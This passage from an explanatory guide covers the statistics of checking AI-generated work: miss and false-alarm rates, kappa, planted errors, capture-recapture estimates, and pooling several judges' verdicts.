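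The organiser should count "cannot tell" answers rather than quietly drop them. Suppose a judge answers "cannot tell" in 20 of 100 cases and gets 72 of the other 80 right. The judge is right in 90% of the decided cases but has correctly settled only 72% of all cases, and someone else has to deal with the 20 left undecided.

### Step 6: Report misses and false alarms separately

A judge's overall accuracy can stay the same while the judge gets worse at spotting mismatches, which is how impostors are caught. In an experiment by Carragher and Hancock, 113 people took the same 80-pair face-matching test three times in one session. Their average accuracy barely changed, from 82% to 81%. But they became more likely to answer "same", so their accuracy on true matches rose from 85% to 92% and their accuracy on mismatches fell from 79% to 70%. The change was smaller when another group took the tests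 about a week apart, which is a reason to keep reviewing sessions short.

Mohanty and colleagues report both that the workers' combined answers removed 75% of the wrong candidates the software had suggested and that they never removed the right one. The workers had only five soldiers to identify, though, so the second result is weak evidence.

Each rate also needs a margin of error, and repeated judgements of one item do not count as new items. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) describes a test of AI code review that ran eight cases several times each. One difference met the usual 0.05 standard for statistical significance when the researchers treated every run as separate evidence (p = 0.017), but not when they grouped the runs by case (p = 0.0625).

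### Why agreement is not accuracy

High agreement between judges doesn't show that they catch errors. If two judges review 100 answers, ten of them wrong, and approve all 100, they agree completely but miss all ten errors. Many evaluations report agreement because it can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when one answer is much more common than the other, as James (2026) explains in *Counting on Consensus*. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

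κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often the judges would agree by chance, given how often each judge gives each verdict. Suppose the two judges each reject five of the 100 answers, with no overlap. They agree on the other 90, so their observed agreement is 90%. Two people who each approved 95% of the answers at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is therefore about −0.05, which means the judges agreed slightly less often than they would by chance.

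Kappa is undefined for the judges who approved everything, because its formula then divides zero by zero. It can also be very low when judges rarely disagree. In *ragR* (2026), two people disagreed about only one of 30 statements, but kappa was zero because one of them had given every statement the same label. In *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three people gave the same label to 84% of items, but kappa was just 0.25. Gwet's AC1, a measure less sensitive to lopsided answers, was 0.88 for the same labels. A reader who saw only one of these numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

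No measure of agreement can reveal a mistake that the judges share. If both judges approve the ten wrong answers and reject the same ten sound ones, kappa is 1, its maximum.

Disagreement is still useful because, if the question has a single right answer, it shows that at least one judge is wrong. Harvey and colleagues advise finding out why people disagree before trying to reduce it. A careless judge may need retraining, but an unclear question needs rewriting, and people may reasonably differ when the answer depends on their values. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated widespread disagreement as carelessness and refused to pay the workers, even though withholding pay could not have fixed a badly written task.

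An organiser can also give a judge some items twice. A judge who changes their answer to an item was wrong at least once. This check takes little effort but is very rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-technology papers that found only 56 reporting it.

### Estimating the errors that everyone missed

Planted errors make it possible to estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose an organiser plants 40 errors in a collection of AI-written reports. The judges catch 22 of them, or 55%. They also find 30 real errors, which the organiser confirms. If the judges caught real errors at the same rate, then:

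real errors = 30 / 0.55 ≈ 55

So the judges probably missed about 25 real errors. Without this estimate, the reports might have seemed clean after 30 corrections.

Forty planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate: 55%, with a 95% interval from about 40% to 69%. The judges would have missed about 13 of 43 real errors if the true rate were 69%, and 45 of 75 if it were 40%. The full uncertainty is a little wider, because chance also affects how many real errors the judges found.

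The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally easy to see. If judges catch real errors at only half the rate of planted ones, they catch 27.5% of them, which means there are about 109 real errors and the judges missed 79.

### When planted errors are unlike real ones

Evidence suggests that planted errors can be too easy to catch. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used AI to insert 1,164 contradictions into versions of 257 AI research papers, then tested several AI reviewing systems. Their own system caught more than 70% of the contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. When they gave it papers that researchers had withdrawn because of real errors, it found 16% to 26% of the errors, depending on how closely its criticism had to match the stated reason for the withdrawal.

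Part of this gap may come from the subject, since Teo and colleagues built the system for machine-learning papers and most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics and physics. Inserted errors can also leave traces. When people read 50 of the contradictions, they judged that 34% did not fit well with the surrounding sentences.

Planted errors can be too hard as well. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid programmers to hide bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The programmers had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three tries. People found these bugs harder to spot than a set of natural ones. However, the natural bugs came from answers in which a reviewer had already noticed a clear problem, so the comparison left out natural bugs that nobody had noticed.

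The first danger is probably greater with AI output. Someone planting errors will naturally think of mistakes that people know about, and these may be the kinds that training on human approval has already removed.

The organiser can reduce this problem by collecting real mistakes by the same model that came to light later, for example when a program failed in use. Another option, suggested by McAleese and colleagues, is to train a model to insert subtle errors that resemble its natural ones. With either method, it helps to report the catch rate for each kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.5 caught 80% of one kind of planted error in astrophysics papers and 22% of another. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), AI reviewers caught 40% to 50% of factual errors but only 9% to 18% of errors that depended on context. An average over all kinds would depend mostly on how many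 of each the organiser planted.

### Comparing two reviewers' lists

An organiser can estimate the number of missed errors without planting any, by having two people review the same work separately and comparing the errors they find. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many in the next catch have marks. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues, 2026), software engineers have used it since 1992 to estimate the defects left after an inspection.

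Suppose the 30 real errors in the AI-written reports came from two reviewers. Anna found 20 and Ben found 22, with 12 on both lists. Ben found 12 of Anna's 20 errors, or 60%. If he was equally good at finding the rest, his 22 errors are 60% of the total:

total errors = (20 × 22) / 12 ≈ 37

They found 30 different errors between them, so this method suggests that they missed about seven. The planted errors suggested that they missed 25.

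Shared blind spots could explain the difference. Suppose there are 55 errors, but 18 are of a kind that neither Anna nor Ben can see. If Anna finds 20 of the other 37 and Ben finds 22, we would expect about 12 to be on both lists, which matches the numbers above. The method has correctly counted the errors they could see, but it misses the other 18 because they appear on neither list. A milder version of the problem arises whenever some errors are easier for everyone to find. Both lists fill up with the easy ones, so they overlap more and the estimate comes out too low.

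*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found this with real inspection data. With fewer than four inspectors, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low.

Other mistakes push the estimate up. If Anna also reports five false alarms and nobody removes them, her list has 25 entries and the estimate rises from 37 to 46. The estimate also rises if the two reviewers describe one error so differently that the organiser counts it twice. Takamatsu and colleagues compare such entries to the "ghost" animals in wildlife surveys, where a faulty genetic test makes one animal look like two. The estimate is also too high if the reviewers divide the work, because their lists hardly overlap.

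If the organiser has removed the false alarms and the reviewers tend to notice the same things, the result is best treated as a minimum. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) gives an invented example in which three AI reviewers pick out 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts judge 120 of those good enough to accept. Among the papers that the third reviewer did not pick, the other two each found 36 good ones, including six that both found. The formula gives an estimate of 216 good papers in this group. The two reviewers found 66 of them, so all three must have missed at least 150. The reviewers therefore found 120 of at least 270 good papers, or at most 44%, even though the experts agreed with most of their choices.

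A more direct approach is to take a random sample of the work that reviewers approved and examine it much more carefully. *TensorBound* did this with bug reports that an initial filter had discarded. Two people examined 600 of them, using the available comments, patches and tests, and found four that the filter should have kept. That rate implies about 45 wrongly discarded reports in total, with an interval from 14 to 111. The filter had kept 264 genuine cases, so it probably caught about 85% of all genuine cases, and almost certainly between 70% and 95%.

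A second review helps only if it can reveal something the first could not. McAleese and colleagues studied ChatGPT answers that one person had rated "flawless". When an AI critic pointed out a problem in these answers, people gave 24% of them a poor rating. A second person working alone gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the critic had selected the answers in its group. But they suggest that another reviewer with the same information may miss much of what the first one missed.

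### Pooling separate judgements

If judges make different mistakes, combining their answers can cancel some of them. Suppose three judges each have a probability p of being right about an item and their mistakes are independent. The probability that a majority is right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case where all three judges are right, and the second covers the three ways exactly two can be right. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. Voting strengthens whichever answer people already tend to give, even a wrong one, so when each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35% of the time.

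Carragher and Hancock tested whether the judges have to be different people. Participants had rated each pair of faces on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", so the researchers could average either one person's three ratings or three different people's ratings.

| Decision based on | Three tests in one session (113 people) | Three tests about a week apart (83 people) |
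|---|---|---|
| One person's first judgement | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| The same person's three judgements | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Three different people's judgements | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Asking the same person again helped a little, because averaging removes some of the random variation in their ratings, but asking different people helped more. Ratings of the same pair by one person correlated at about 0.7, while ratings by two people correlated at about 0.5, so different people shared fewer of their mistakes, though they still shared some. If three people who were each right 81.8% of the time made independent mistakes on equally difficult pairs, their majority vote would be right about 91% of the time.

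The gains differed between matches and mismatches. In the single session, averaging one person's three judgements lowered accuracy on mismatches from 79% to 76%, because that person was drifting towards answering "same". Averaging the judgements of three different people gave 82%. Pooling helped most with pairs that people got right about 70% of the time. This is consistent with the formula, since very easy pairs leave little room for improvement and pooling doesn't help when people are only guessing.

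This matters for AI oversight, where people often catch fewer than half of the errors. In the experiment where people questioned GPT-3.5, they caught about 40% of wrong answers and rejected about 20% of sound ones. With three independent judges who each have those rates, the result depends on the rule for combining their verdicts.

| Reject an answer if | Wrong answers caught | Sound answers rejected |
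|---|---|---|
| A single judge rejects it | 40% | 20% |
| At least two of three judges reject it | 35% | 10% |
| Any of three judges rejects it | 78% | 49% |

If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, the majority vote raises overall accuracy from 72% to about 79%, but it catches fewer of the wrong answers. An organiser who looked only at accuracy would think the panel was a better safeguard than one person.

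Three judges do have more information than one, and sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.6 to 0.9 with the majority rule and 0.8 with the "any judge" rule. Under the majority rule, the gain takes the form of fewer sound answers being rejected. Where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm, the organiser should use a stricter rule and send the rejected answers for a second check. The calculation assumes that judges make mistakes independently. Real judges often share mistakes, so they would gain less from any of these rules.

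It also helps to collect confidence ratings. If two judges disagree but one is sure and the other is guessing, averaging their ratings gives an answer, while a plain "right" or "wrong" from each would leave a tie. The judges should give these ratings before they talk to each other, since a discussion can spread one person's mistake to the rest.

### When nobody knows the answers

Some of the work that most needs checking has no known answers, so the organiser can test the judges in the nearest subjects that do have them. For example, if a panel of chemists will review AI-designed experiments on a new class of materials, the organiser could plant errors in published experiments from the chemists' own speciality, then from other areas of chemistry, then from physics.

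The purpose is to see how quickly accuracy falls as the work gets further from what the judges know. The drop can be large. In the experiment with silent defects in AI-written code, beginners were much less accurate than advanced programmers. McAleese and colleagues' reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, but some still lacked knowledge they needed, such as how a particular software library works.

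Suppose the chemists catch 70% of the errors in their own speciality, 55% in other areas of chemistry and 40% in physics. Predicting 25% for the new materials by extending the line assumes that the line is straight and that "distance" from chemistry means the same thing in each direction, and nobody knows whether either is true. The organiser can at least test the method by using the first two results to predict the third before looking at it. If that prediction fails, the organiser has no reason to trust a prediction about a subject where nobody can check it.

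Another source of answers is old work whose faults were found later. Teo and colleagues used withdrawn papers containing errors that the papers' writers had missed at first. Judges must not be able to look up the outcome, so they turned off their system's literature search for this test. The reasons for withdrawal can be vague. The only reason given for one withdrawal was a flaw in "Lemma 9", so it was hard to tell whether a reviewer who doubted the proof of that lemma had found the same flaw.

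Finally, evaluators should claim only what they tested. If chemists caught 40% of the errors planted in physics papers, the evaluators can report that figure, but it doesn't justify saying that experts have verified the model's work on new materials, even if the same chemists read every page of that work.

This applies most when the judges find no errors. If a perfect judge finds none in 150 independent answers, the upper limit on the error rate is, by a common rule, about 3/150, or 2%, with 95% confidence. If the judges catch only 40% of errors, the limit rises to 5%. If nobody has measured how often they catch errors in that subject, finding none does not set a limit.
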